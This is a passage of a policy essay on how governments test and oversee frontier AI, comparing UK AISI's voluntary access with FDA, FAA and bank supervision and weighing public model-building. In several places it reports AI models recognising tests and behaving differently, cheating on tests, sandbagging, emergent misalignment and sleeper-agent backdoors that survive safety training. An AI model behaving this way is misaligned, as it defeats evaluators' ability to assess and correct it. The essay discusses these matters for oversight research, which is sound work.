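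The bill is unlikely to become law. According to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 250 House seats in November 2026. Overcoming a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to support the bill, which Wiblin thinks is probably achievable for an AI bill. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, which would require at least 11 Republican senators and perhaps 40 Republican representatives. He thinks narrower measures, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports to Congress, have a better chance. Either would give officials information about the internal use of models but no right to test them.

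### The case for staying voluntary

Voluntary access has been fast. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and AISI published its test results within six days. Two days after that, the UK government wrote to business leaders about the threat, telling them that AISI had found Mythos to be "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had assessed before. When the European Commission requests access under the AI Act, it has to give its legal basis, its reasons and a deadline, and a company could dispute each of them.

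Companies may also be more forthcoming when they aren't facing a regulator. They have given AISI versions of their models without safeguards and scores from their filters, and their engineers can explain an odd result by phone. A company compelled to give access might supply only what the law required and send every question through its lawyers. In the June debate, the British minister attributed AISI's early access to developers' respect for it.

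This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The European power is too new for anyone to compare the two approaches properly. AISI's speed also owes a lot to advantages that don't depend on voluntary access and that a regulator could also have. Farrell notes that AISI can pay technical experts double the normal civil-service salary and recruit them faster.

A tester that relies on a developer's goodwill also has no say over what the developer does next. According to one member of the House of Lords, AISI found ways round the safeguards of Mythos and Fable 5 before launch, including some that could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and Anthropic released the model anyway. The member asked for a statutory power to delay such launches. The minister replied that existing regulators in each sector were best placed to handle AI risks.

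Ministers' position on statutory powers for AISI has changed little in more than a year. Asked about such powers in July 2025, Clark (2025) said that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use (*AI Security Institute*). The chair of the Commons science committee asked again on 4 September 2026 whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after the Hugging Face attack (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). By 23 September the government's position had softened slightly. Narayan (2026) told Byrne that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Yet at the end of November Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

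A British law could require a company to let AISI test a model before selling it in Britain. This would work if the company wanted British customers and was free to comply. The law could not make an American company break an American export ban, and it would not cover a model that was not for sale in Britain, such as Mythos 5.1. If a company refused testing, Britain would have to block the model, and British security teams would lose a tool that defenders elsewhere could use. The signatories of the June letter made the same complaint about Washington's controls.

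Farrell proposes combining British expertise with European enforcement powers. Companies could keep cooperating informally, and the legal right would matter mainly if one of them stopped. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI also reduce its dependence on early access, for example by developing Inspect, its free testing software, which other governments' institutes already use. That work would be useful even when AISI had no access to a new model, but it would not help ministers learn what that model could do.

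## How other regulators understand products they do not make

The American government approves medicines and airliners and supervises banks without making drugs or airliners or competing for deposits. People who think governments needn't build AI models often cite this, and the comparison supports them, since none of these regulators has needed a rival product. But the regulators all have legal powers that UK AISI and CAISI lack, and even with those powers they have missed serious dangers.

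### Medicines

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company has to show that the drug is safe and effective, so the FDA can withhold approval until it gets the evidence it wants.

The FDA gets involved years before a drug is ready for sale. Before a company first gives an experimental drug to people, it must send the agency its laboratory and animal results and its plan for the trial, then wait 30 days, during which the agency can block the trial. The later application for approval includes data on individual patients, so the FDA's statisticians can redo the company's analysis. The application also describes how the company makes the drug and checks each batch, and inspectors can visit the factory and read its production records.

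The FDA looks at manufacturing because one good sample doesn't prove the next batch will be good. In 2008 American patients had severe reactions to heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines, and reports linked the drug to dozens of deaths. Somebody had mixed in a cheaper substance that was similar enough to heparin to pass the standard tests. The FDA had never inspected the Chinese plant that made the active ingredient, and admitted it had confused the plant with one with a similar name.

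An inspection might not have caught the fraud, which may have happened further up the supply chain. But when a bad product can pass the test, the best remaining evidence is the company's records of how it was made. AI testers have the same problem with a model that recognises a test and behaves well until the test is over. The FDA can demand a factory's records by law, but outsiders have seen AI companies' training records only by invitation.

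### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

An airliner can't carry passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The law lets the FAA delegate examination and testing to qualified private people, and it delegates much of this work at Boeing, where employees approve parts of a new design on the agency's behalf. The FAA's Boeing office checks their work and certifies whatever the agency has not delegated. The office had just 47 employees, according to World of Aviation.

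Most of the world's aviation authorities delegate this way because a manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone else. The arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA first certified in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input, contributed to both accidents.

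The FAA then asked 28 specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign authorities, led by an independent chair, to review the certification. Their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), describes how the agency lost track of the software. Boeing had designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed and then adapted it to work at low speed too. The change turned MCAS from a "relatively benign" function into a much more aggressive one, but some certification documents didn't reflect this. The documents were also long and fragmented, and those Boeing submitted never evaluated MCAS as a complete function. The FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge for itself whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

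The FAA board that assesses pilot training also knew too little about MCAS, because the draft manual for flight crews no longer mentioned it. Boeing had assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that pilots would immediately correct heavy forces on the controls, but the crews of the two flights didn't react that way.

According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the FAA's Boeing office may have had too few specialists on the project, and some of its engineers had limited experience with key technical features of the plane. The FAA also had very few experts in how people and machines interact. There were signs that the Boeing employees acting for the FAA had come under undue pressure.

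In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that this still led to a "significant misunderstanding" of the MCAS software. The FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. Gates (2021) explains in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the agency relied on Boeing to say which changes were significant, and Boeing didn't flag MCAS.

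Governments that test AI depend on companies in a similar way. Under Executive Order 14409, a developer chooses whether to ask if its model is covered. The developer also knows about changes to the model that officials have no reason to suspect.

If the FAA's engineers had designed flight controls themselves, they might have asked sooner what happens when software written for one manoeuvre takes on another. But Boeing's engineers had that experience and still got it wrong. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, quotes the committee's Democratic staff, who blamed the Boeing engineers' "faulty technical assumptions" as well as "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA".

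The FAA responded by doing more of the work itself. When it recertified the 737 MAX in November 2020, it decided whether the design changes met the rules instead of delegating those decisions to Boeing, HSToday reports. It also made Boeing document how the changes affected the system that contains MCAS and the safety of the whole aircraft.

### Banks

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to bank examiners. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company reasons that a large bank understands its own risks better than any outside observer, so regulators put examiners inside it to spot dangerous risk-taking in time. Anthropic admits that the parallel isn't perfect.

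The largest difference between the Federal Reserve's examiners and METR's researchers is legal. The Federal Reserve can examine the books and affairs of its member banks and demand any reports it considers necessary. Its examiners read internal risk reports, question managers and check the models that a bank uses to estimate its losses. If a bank doesn't fix the problems they find, the Federal Reserve can order it to, and can stop it from growing, as it did with Wells Fargo in 2018. METR's researchers are at Anthropic by invitation and can't give orders.

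Bank examiners also work for a public body. Banks may have to pay fees towards their supervision and can sometimes change regulators by changing their type of charter, or licence, but they can't avoid public examiners. Anthropic's funding arrangements vary by evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic wants evaluators who don't depend on it financially, yet it will pay Accenture directly for its evaluation work. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no settled standards yet for evaluators' funding, access or reporting.

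Examiners with strong legal powers can still fail, as they did with Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed on 10 March 2023. The bank had put much of its money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. Nearly all its deposits were above the deposit insurance limit, so its customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. They withdrew $42 billion on 9 March and were on course to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

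The Federal Reserve published a review of its supervision of Silicon Valley Bank seven weeks after the bank failed in March 2023. It found that in 2020, 2021 and 2022 examiners had noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but they issued no formal finding about them until November 2022. They were planning to lower the bank's rating for this risk when the bank failed. By then the bank had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. It had also changed the assumptions in its own risk measurements so that the risk looked smaller.

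According to the review, supervisors hadn't appreciated how serious Silicon Valley Bank's problems were as it grew, and hadn't made it fix the ones they found quickly enough. The review attributed this partly to looser rules and a policy change that had made supervisors less assertive. The bank is an imperfect test of resident examiners, because it wasn't one of the giant banks that get the closest supervision and had moved to the Federal Reserve's large-bank programme only in 2021. But the examiners had seen enough to worry them well before the collapse, so faster action would probably have helped more than greater access.

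An AI evaluator could easily end up in the same position. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alarm in June 2026, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. An outsider who had seen that alarm would have needed the authority to stop the test and the confidence to do so on incomplete evidence.

### What the failures have in common with AI testing

| | Medicines | Airliners | Banks |
|---|---|---|---|
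| Regulator | FDA | FAA | Federal Reserve |
| What it can see | Patient data, production records, factories | Designs, safety assessments and tests, though the maker's staff approve many of them | Accounts, internal risk reports, managers |
| Main power | No sale without approval | No passenger flights without certification | Can examine a bank and order changes |
| Failure | Contaminated heparin, 2008 | 737 MAX, 2018–2019 | Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 |
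| What went wrong | It never inspected the plant | It didn't understand how the software had changed | It acted too slowly on known weaknesses |

Running a state-owned drug company would not have stopped the FDA from mixing up two factories, and running a state-owned bank would not have made the Federal Reserve's examiners bolder. The case for a regulator building the product itself is strongest for the 737 MAX, where the FAA lacked technical understanding. But the FAA could have got much of that understanding by hiring more specialists and delegating less to Boeing.

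These governments do have some practical experience, however. NASA builds and flies experimental aircraft, and its staff took part in the 737 MAX review. The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, runs laboratories and clinical trials. The Federal Reserve operates payment systems and trades bonds. So although the regulators don't make the products they regulate, they can draw on public employees who have done similar work. An AI regulator has few such people, because neither Britain nor the United States has a public laboratory that trains frontier models.

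### Expertise inside the regulator

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine inspection and auditing regimes, most of them American, to assess how much of the work a public body should do itself. It examines who writes the tests, who collects the evidence and who judges it in fields from aviation and medical devices to accounting. Public bodies tended to do more of this work where potential harm was high, risks were uncertain, checking was expensive and the information was sensitive. They also did more where a few companies dominated the market.

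On this basis, Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies carry out the most sensitive AI tests themselves, particularly those that need grey-box or white-box access. Private firms supervised by public bodies could run standard benchmarks and check companies' management and security.

The study describes what governments do but doesn't measure whether it works. Aviation is one of its main examples of heavy public involvement, but Boeing's employees made a high percentage of the approvals for the 737 MAX. It is also unclear which regulated industries AI most resembles. Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 to 3 on factors such as potential harm and market concentration. Accounting averaged 1.43, aviation 2.43 and cybersecurity at nuclear plants 2.66. AI's score could range from 1.7 to 2.86, depending on how dangerous it turns out to be and how the industry develops. A government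 that expects AI to be about as risky as accounting would have little reason to follow the study's advice.

One that takes the danger seriously would need a lot of staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that 1,800 people work on the relevant checks in American aviation and 1,200 in medical devices, and that 70–90% of them are technical specialists. They then adjusted these numbers to the size of the American AI industry in 2024, which they put at $25 billion:

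| Field | Staff on these checks | Adjusted to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |

The nuclear figure is the least useful, because it comes from multiplying a staff of 40 by at least 30. Stein and colleagues call all these estimates rough and concede that a bigger industry doesn't necessarily need more audits. Their conclusion that a country such as the United States would need hundreds of people is still plausible. They expect that collecting evidence on a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors, twice as many as METR has at Anthropic for all subjects combined.

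Regulators also learn by doing the tests themselves. Stein and colleagues write that in aviation and healthcare, public bodies learned enough from years of access to write standard guidelines, and private auditors could then take over some of the work. A government that delegates from the start may never know enough to judge the auditors. Companies may also withhold what they know, as Stein and colleagues say oil companies did with their research on climate change.

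Brundage and colleagues would give private auditors a much larger role, because they don't want to rely entirely on governments for expertise and speed. They propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", with standards approved by the government, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Their concern is fair, given how often CAISI has changed directors, and private auditors may well reassure customers and investors. But the practical knowledge would stay with the auditors. A government that wants to understand frontier models first-hand would get more from the approach of Stein and colleagues, as long as it can recruit the people.

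### Where the comparison weakens

An aircraft inspector usually has an agreed standard to check against. Stein and colleagues counted 338 international standards for aircraft and space vehicles, with another 28 under development. For advanced AI, they could cite only 12 requests for standards under discussion at a European committee. Charnock and colleagues note that there is also no common way to describe how much access a tester had. Without agreed standards, a company can dispute a bad result by challenging how the test was done.

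The Joint Authorities Technical Review warns that as aircraft grow more complex, a plane can comply with every rule and still be unsafe, because the rules won't cover every way its systems can interact. This would be a bigger problem for AI, because people use one general-purpose model for thousands of tasks that nobody has listed in advance.

AI models also change much faster than drugs or aircraft. Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in June 2012 and received it more than four and a half years later. UK AISI's longest known test of an unreleased model lasted eight days. The two periods aren't strictly comparable, because Boeing spent much of that time designing the plane, but the FAA could follow the design as it developed.

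Once the FAA has certified an airliner, it can reuse much of that work when it certifies the next version. Its rules require new checks only on the parts that a change affects, and some of the requirements for the 737 MAX dated from 1967. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that this approach worked well for separate changes but missed their combined effects. An AI regulator would have much less to reuse. Further training can adjust numbers throughout a model, so it is hard to rule out an effect on any part of its behaviour.

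Brundage and colleagues say that some audit conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. Automated checks would run continuously on the fast-changing parts of a system, and auditors would return after a major release or a serious incident. This would be a good way to keep findings current, but auditors would need continued access after the initial test.

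AI companies also can't fully explain why their models behave as they do. Doctors have likewise prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without knowing exactly how it works, and the FDA doesn't require an explanation before it approves a drug. It relies mainly on trials, which work because a drug acts in much the same way on similar patients inside and outside the trial. An AI model, however, can recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

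Banks are a closer match in this respect, because they also know when they are being examined and can make themselves look safer. Bank examiners deal with this partly by reading the records a bank keeps for its own use. AI evaluators can do the same with training records and the written reasoning of a company's agents. But examiners have had generations to learn what a failing bank's accounts look like, while AI evaluators are only beginning to learn what to look for and can't always trust a model's written reasoning.

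## What a public body would learn by building its own models

A government team that trained its own models would learn which training choices cause which behaviour, which testers of finished models mostly have to guess. It could learn much of this from small models that cost between tens of thousands and a few million dollars each. A frontier model would cost several times UK AISI's annual budget, and companies might stop sharing their models with a government that competed with them.

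### Proposals for a public laboratory

The best-known proposal is a "CERN for AI", named after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments jointly fund. In *CERN for AI*, the International Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argues that a joint European project could supply the computing power to build frontier models. The think tank expects the project to bring a stronger economy, better security and more trustworthy AI. Its paper *EU needs a CERN moment* puts the cost at €30 billion to €35 billion, and its *Building CERN for AI* argues that doing nothing could cost far more.

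The think tank comes closest to an argument about first-hand understanding in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, where it says that training large models would give researchers experience of big projects with difficult hardware problems. Few people outside a handful of companies have that experience, and testing models doesn't provide it.

Miles Brundage, who also led the paper *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposes a more ambitious version in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*. A pooled project would develop AI for global, civilian uses and eventually become the leading developer. Its staff would then understand the world's best model because they had built it, but they would first have to overtake companies with far more money than any public AI project has had.

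Public AI (2025), a group that promotes AI as a public good, prefers the comparison with Airbus, the aircraft maker that several European countries set up together. It wants a laboratory that many countries own jointly, and calls the belief that only big technology companies can lead "a dangerous myth".

According to a comment under the LessWrong post *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, the Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank, has counted 14 prominent proposals and three existing projects that use the CERN label. Some of the proposals would build frontier models, but others would supply computing power or set up an international institute to test models, so a politician who endorses a CERN for AI may be asking for a bigger AISI.

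A public body that built its own models would still need access to those of AI companies. Chatham House, the British foreign-affairs institute, says that a CERN-like body studying the safety of frontier models would need privileged access to the companies' best models.

### What British ministers want

Britain's loss of access in September 2026 strengthened the case for British technology. LBC reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, planned to argue in his speech of 12 October that Britain must develop more technology itself to have a greater say over AI. In the speech, he refused to accept a future in which Britain relies on technologies "it cannot understand or control", according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*.

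Stan (2026) reports in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off* that George Williamson, who heads Britain's national AI institute, the Alan Turing Institute, had made a similar case two days earlier. He worries about defence, health care and other services that might depend on a foreign system. But he doubts that Britain can match the biggest companies' funding and suggests smaller models that startups could use, as UA.News' *ATI head urges Britain to develop its own AI* reports.

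A week after Narayan's speech, the government's own science advisers, the Council for Science and Technology, went further. They warned that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" with little influence over the technology, according to CNA's *UK risks becoming 'AI customer' rather than creator, advisers warn*. They recommended exploring a publicly governed British model for researchers, startups and public services, while keeping access to the best foreign models.

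These are mostly arguments about supply and influence. A British model would keep running if the US government cut off access to American ones, even if no British official understood how it worked. When Narayan discussed understanding AI in the same speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), he pointed to AISI and its more than a hundred technical experts.

The government is also paying companies to build AI technology instead of building it itself. In November its Sovereign AI fund invested in Fractile, a British chip designer, and Narayan said Britain "needs to build more of the technology that powers" AI, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. The British startup Cosine plans a frontier model called Lumen Sovereign, with support from BT, HSBC and BAE Systems. It will train the model on Isambard-AI,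 a public supercomputer in Bristol, according to Constantin (2026) in *Cosine rallies UK giants to build a sovereign AI model*. Officials would still be outsiders to that model's development, although Parliament could pass a law requiring Cosine to open its records.

### Skill that documents don't carry

The best argument for building models as a way to understand them comes from the sociology of science. Explicit knowledge can be written down and sent to other people, while tacit knowledge is skill that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* takes these definitions from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi.

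In the classic study, Harry Collins followed the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser, as it spread from a laboratory in Quebec to others in America and Britain. He first described the study in *The TEA Set* (1974). In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, he reports that no scientist managed to build the laser from written sources alone, and that everyone who succeeded had learned part of what they needed through personal contact.

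In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives an example of what the documents left out. The laser needed a big, heavy capacitor very close to its top electrode. Someone who had visited a working laboratory would build a metal frame to hold it there, but someone with only a circuit diagram would put it on the bench, making the connecting lead too long for the laser to work. The diagram was correct, but it didn't show that the length of the lead mattered.

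Nobody built a working laser if their informant was a "middle man" who hadn't built one himself. This suggests that a government would struggle to learn from an outside evaluator, such as METR, how companies train models. The evaluator may have read thousands of training records and still have no practical skill to pass on.

A lack of tacit knowledge can also delay research for years. Russian scientists measured a property of sapphire crystals, roughly how long they go on vibrating, about 20 years before anyone in the West repeated the result in 1999. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins attributes at least some of the delay to missing tacit skill.

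The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) make the same argument about nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. Physicists on the wartime bomb project expected the design work to be simple. MacKenzie and Spinardi recall in The Independent that Eugene Wigner even advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its task would be too easy. The laboratory eventually had several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if everybody stopped designing nuclear weapons and no new designers learned from the old ones, the world would partly lose the ability to make them.

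Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes a well-known counterexample. In the 1960s the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from public information. By 1967 they had a design that Livermore's experts apparently considered credible. But they never had to build it, and when they needed the result of an experiment, the laboratory worked it out for them. They showed that capable people can make a lot of progress with documents and quick answers to their questions.

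AI training probably depends less on tacit knowledge than laser building did. A computer can copy code exactly, whereas equipment varied between laser laboratories. Several groups publish their code, data and settings, and anyone with enough chips can rerun them. The tacit part is mostly judgement, such as telling whether a sudden jump in a model's errors will pass or ruin the run. A government also has an easier task than Collins's scientists, who needed a laser that worked. Officials can write better rules even if they only partly understand how a model came to behave as it does.

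### Research as a way to learn from others

Economists have a related idea called absorptive capacity, a term Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced in a 1990 paper of that name. They defined it as a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, take it in and use it commercially. This ability depends on what the firm already knows, which comes partly from its own research. Doing research therefore helps a firm understand other people's discoveries as well as make its own.

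Cohen and Levinthal supported this with data on 1,719 business units in American manufacturing. They found that firms' spending on research responded to how hard it was to learn from outside sources, as you'd expect if firms do research partly to learn. This evidence is indirect, because it measures spending rather than learning. It's also about research in general, so it supports the case for a testing institute that does its own experiments, as AISI does, at least as well as the case for a public frontier model.

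In his Mansion House speech (2025), Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, described how Soviet officials got hold of an American microchip, the SN-51, and ordered their engineers to copy it exactly. Kyle blamed the failure of this approach on a lack of domestic research capacity at a time when chips were changing too fast for copying to keep up. He was arguing for investment, so he had reason to tell the story that way. Still, a government that held a frontier model's weights would be in a similar position, because it would have a perfect copy of the current model but little idea how to build its successor.

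### What a training team finds out

A public body that builds its own models can train two that are identical except for one change and see what effect it has. This could help explain why one model flatters its users more than another, which is hard to determine by testing existing products that differ in many ways.

For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers from AISI and the non-profit EleutherAI trained a set of models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights). They trained some on ordinary data and others on data from which they had filtered out documents related to biological weapons. The filtered models knew much less about that subject and did about as well on everything else. They also resisted relearning the subject during up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material. But they could still use dangerous information included in the prompt.

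If a company says it can't remove weapons knowledge without spoiling its model, an official can point to a case where filtering worked and ask how the company's data differs. She couldn't have got this evidence by testing finished models, because their makers don't sell filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model.

Training teams also learn what goes wrong. Meta reported that when it trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, on 16,384 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Faulty hardware caused most of them. A team at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, traced some sudden jumps in its model's errors to documents that repeated the same few words, and began filtering them out. Both teams published these findings, so an official can read them without training anything. But someone who has run a cluster for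 two months would know what else to ask, such as who decides to restart a failed run and whether anyone records the reason.

What does a run cost? In January 2025 investors panicked over a claim by the Chinese company DeepSeek that training its V3 model had taken only $5.6 million worth of computing, and Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. A team with training experience could have checked the claim that afternoon. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations for each parameter the model uses and each token it reads. DeepSeek's model uses 37 billion parameters at a time and read 14.8 trillion tokens:

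6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip-hours for this stage (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour), or about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour. A Swiss university team got about 1.05 × 10¹⁸ from comparable chips when it trained its model Apertus, so DeepSeek's figure is believable for a skilled team. An experienced team would also have known that the $5.6 million excluded DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek had said so itself, though many news reports didn't mention it.

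Analysts who had never trained a large model made much the same calculation at the time, so this is only a modest argument for building models. Experience would help more in judging claims that can't be checked by calculation, such as Anthropic's statement that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research. Someone who has recently done such research would know which tasks are routine and which ones determine whether a model improves.

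### The cost of a frontier model

AISI's annual budget is about £66 million, or roughly $88 million at $1.33 to the pound. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that the computing for xAI's Grok 4, a leading model released in July 2025, cost about $490 million. That is more than five and a half years of AISI's budget, and newer models may well have cost more.

A single training run is also only part of the cost of building a model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, most of it on experiments and other work besides the final training runs of the models it released. Developers learn from these experiments which choices cause which behaviour. A government that paid for one big run and no experiments would get a model but miss much of what developers learn by building one.

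The companies' total spending is on a different scale. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, and Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. That is about $83 million an hour:

| | Cost | Time for the four companies to spend it |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's annual budget | $88 million | 64 minutes |
| Grok 4's training, as Epoch AI estimated it | $490 million | 6 hours |
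| A CERN for AI, at €30 billion (about $35 billion) | $35 billion | 18 days |

This comparison makes building look more hopeless than it is, because most of the $725 billion isn't spent on training frontier models. It covers data centres, land, power supplies and network equipment, much of which will run models for customers or host ordinary websites and business software. Amazon's share includes warehouses and delivery. Some of what the money buys will also last for years, so it will serve more than a single year's models.

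The total is a better guide to the cost of staying at the frontier. A government that trained one model as good as Grok 4 would have matched a single company's product from July 2025, and it would need to pay for training the next one almost as soon as it finished.

### Arguments against building

*The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026), from the Tony Blair Institute think tank, argues on economic grounds that building a British equivalent of ChatGPT would be a mistake. It argues that Britain can't compete at the frontier because of the scale and capital required, and doesn't have to. There are also good reasons to think that a public model would be a poor way to understand private ones.

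A public body whose model was well behind the leading ones would learn mainly about its own model. For example, a public laboratory with a smaller model and a different training method would have had no particular reason to expect the message boards that OpenAI's agents set up.

A public body that built its own models would also learn about only one way of training them. If its staff had caught their model cheating on tests, they might have blamed a mistake in their own scoring and fixed it. AISI could tell that the problem went beyond one developer because it could check models from several companies.

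Building its own models could also put a government's access to companies' unreleased models at risk. Companies already worry that evaluators will carry secrets to a competitor, and a government with its own model would be a competitor. OpenAI's standard terms forbid customers from using its models' output to develop competing ones. A government could put its builders and testers in separate organisations and stop them from sharing what they learned, much as a law firm separates teams that work for rival clients. But the testers would then learn little from the builders' experience, which was the reason for building a model.

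How much companies would object probably depends on what the government built. Anthropic is unlikely to worry about a small research model that isn't for sale, but it might well worry about a national model offered to every British hospital and bank, which is close to what the science advisers want to explore.

A public laboratory might also add to the competition that governments say worries them. The European Commission took up the idea of a CERN for AI in early 2025. Research Professional News' *‘Cern for AI’ seen as a positive step* (2025) reports that Elliot Jones of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned at the time against "a race towards training ever-bigger models in the name of 'sovereignty'". He pointed out that governments had created the original CERN to advance fundamental science, not simply to build bigger facilities.

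The objection that a public model would speed up the AI race depends on how good the model is. A model two years behind the leaders wouldn't push them to move faster, but a public body would learn less from it about their models. One good enough to show what the next frontier model will do would add to the competition. It is therefore hard to design a public frontier project that is both informative and harmless, which is a reason to consider smaller projects.

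### Fully open models

Some public and non-profit groups already train models and publish almost everything about them. This goes further than releasing the weights alone.

The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released the Apertus language models in September 2025. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,000 languages. Training took about 6 million chip-hours on Alps, a public supercomputer. At $2 a chip-hour, a price often used for such estimates, that would cost about $12 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

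The Swiss team that built Apertus set out to respect copyright and privacy. It left out websites whose owners had told AI companies not to collect their text, even when its copy predated the objection. It also changed the training formula to make the model less likely to repeat passages word for word. A regulator can see from this that a developer can honour such objections in practice, and can read the code that does it, but can't learn what a frontier company would lose by doing the same.

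The Allen Institute for AI's models are called OLMo. Its OLMo 3 release of November 2025 includes the training data, the code and checkpoints from every stage. The institute estimated that its main 32-billion-parameter model took 56 days on 1,024 chips:

56 days × 24 hours × 1,024 chips ≈ 1.38 million chip-hours, or $2.75 million at $2 each

Public money pays for some of this work. In 2025 America's National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the institute and its partners $152 million to develop open models for science, about half of it from the foundation.

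Researchers have already used open models to correct a misleading impression given by less open ones. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Chinese model, gained 21 percentage points on a standard mathematics test after training with random rewards for its answers, compared with 29 points with correct rewards. Random rewards often failed to improve OLMo 2 and Meta's Llama 3. Many research teams had been using Qwen models to study reinforcement learning, so some findings they thought were general may have been specific to one company's models. The cause was hard to identify because outsiders could not inspect Qwen's training data, whereas they can search OLMo's.

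A government can benefit from this without training a model. AISI's staff can download OLMo's checkpoints and practise the training-run investigations that companies rarely allow. Reading another team's records isn't the same as making the decisions, as Collins's scientists discovered, but it costs almost nothing and nobody objects to it.

The Tony Blair Institute goes further, proposing a British open-source laboratory that would grow out of i.AI, a team that builds AI tools inside government. The laboratory would adapt existing open models for health and science rather than train one from scratch, so its staff would learn about post-training but little about pretraining. That is less of a drawback than it was two years ago, because much of the recent progress has come from post-training.

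### Small models for one question

The cheapest way to build a model is to train a small one, or retrain an existing one, to study a single behaviour. Researchers call a model with a deliberate fault a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study. AISI's sandbagging contest used such models.

Small models can reproduce surprising faults in large ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. Another group soon produced the same effect in a model with half a billion parameters, which makes the effect cheap enough for a student to study. If a company reported something similar in a frontier model, a government team could begin looking for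 the cause the same week.

Results from small models can be misleading. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. They then tried to remove the fault with standard safety training, but it persisted most in the largest models. A government that had run this experiment only on small models would have overestimated how well safety training works.

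Testers can reduce this danger by training models of several sizes and checking whether the effect grows with size. They still have to extrapolate from the largest of these to a frontier model, so they need companies' models to check the result. Building small models and testing large ones work best together, and AISI already does some of both.

### Public computing

Britain has enough public computing for research models but not for a frontier one. Isambard-AI cost about £225 million and has 5,400 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, according to the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI*. This table shows roughly how long each model would take to train on the whole machine. The chip-hours for the *Deep Ignorance* model are based on the assumption that the team used its chips as efficiently as the Swiss did, and those for Grok 4 are converted from Epoch AI's cost estimate at $2 per chip-hour.

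| Model | Parameters | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Time on Isambard-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One *Deep Ignorance* model | 6.9 billion | 22,000 | $44,000 | 4 hours |
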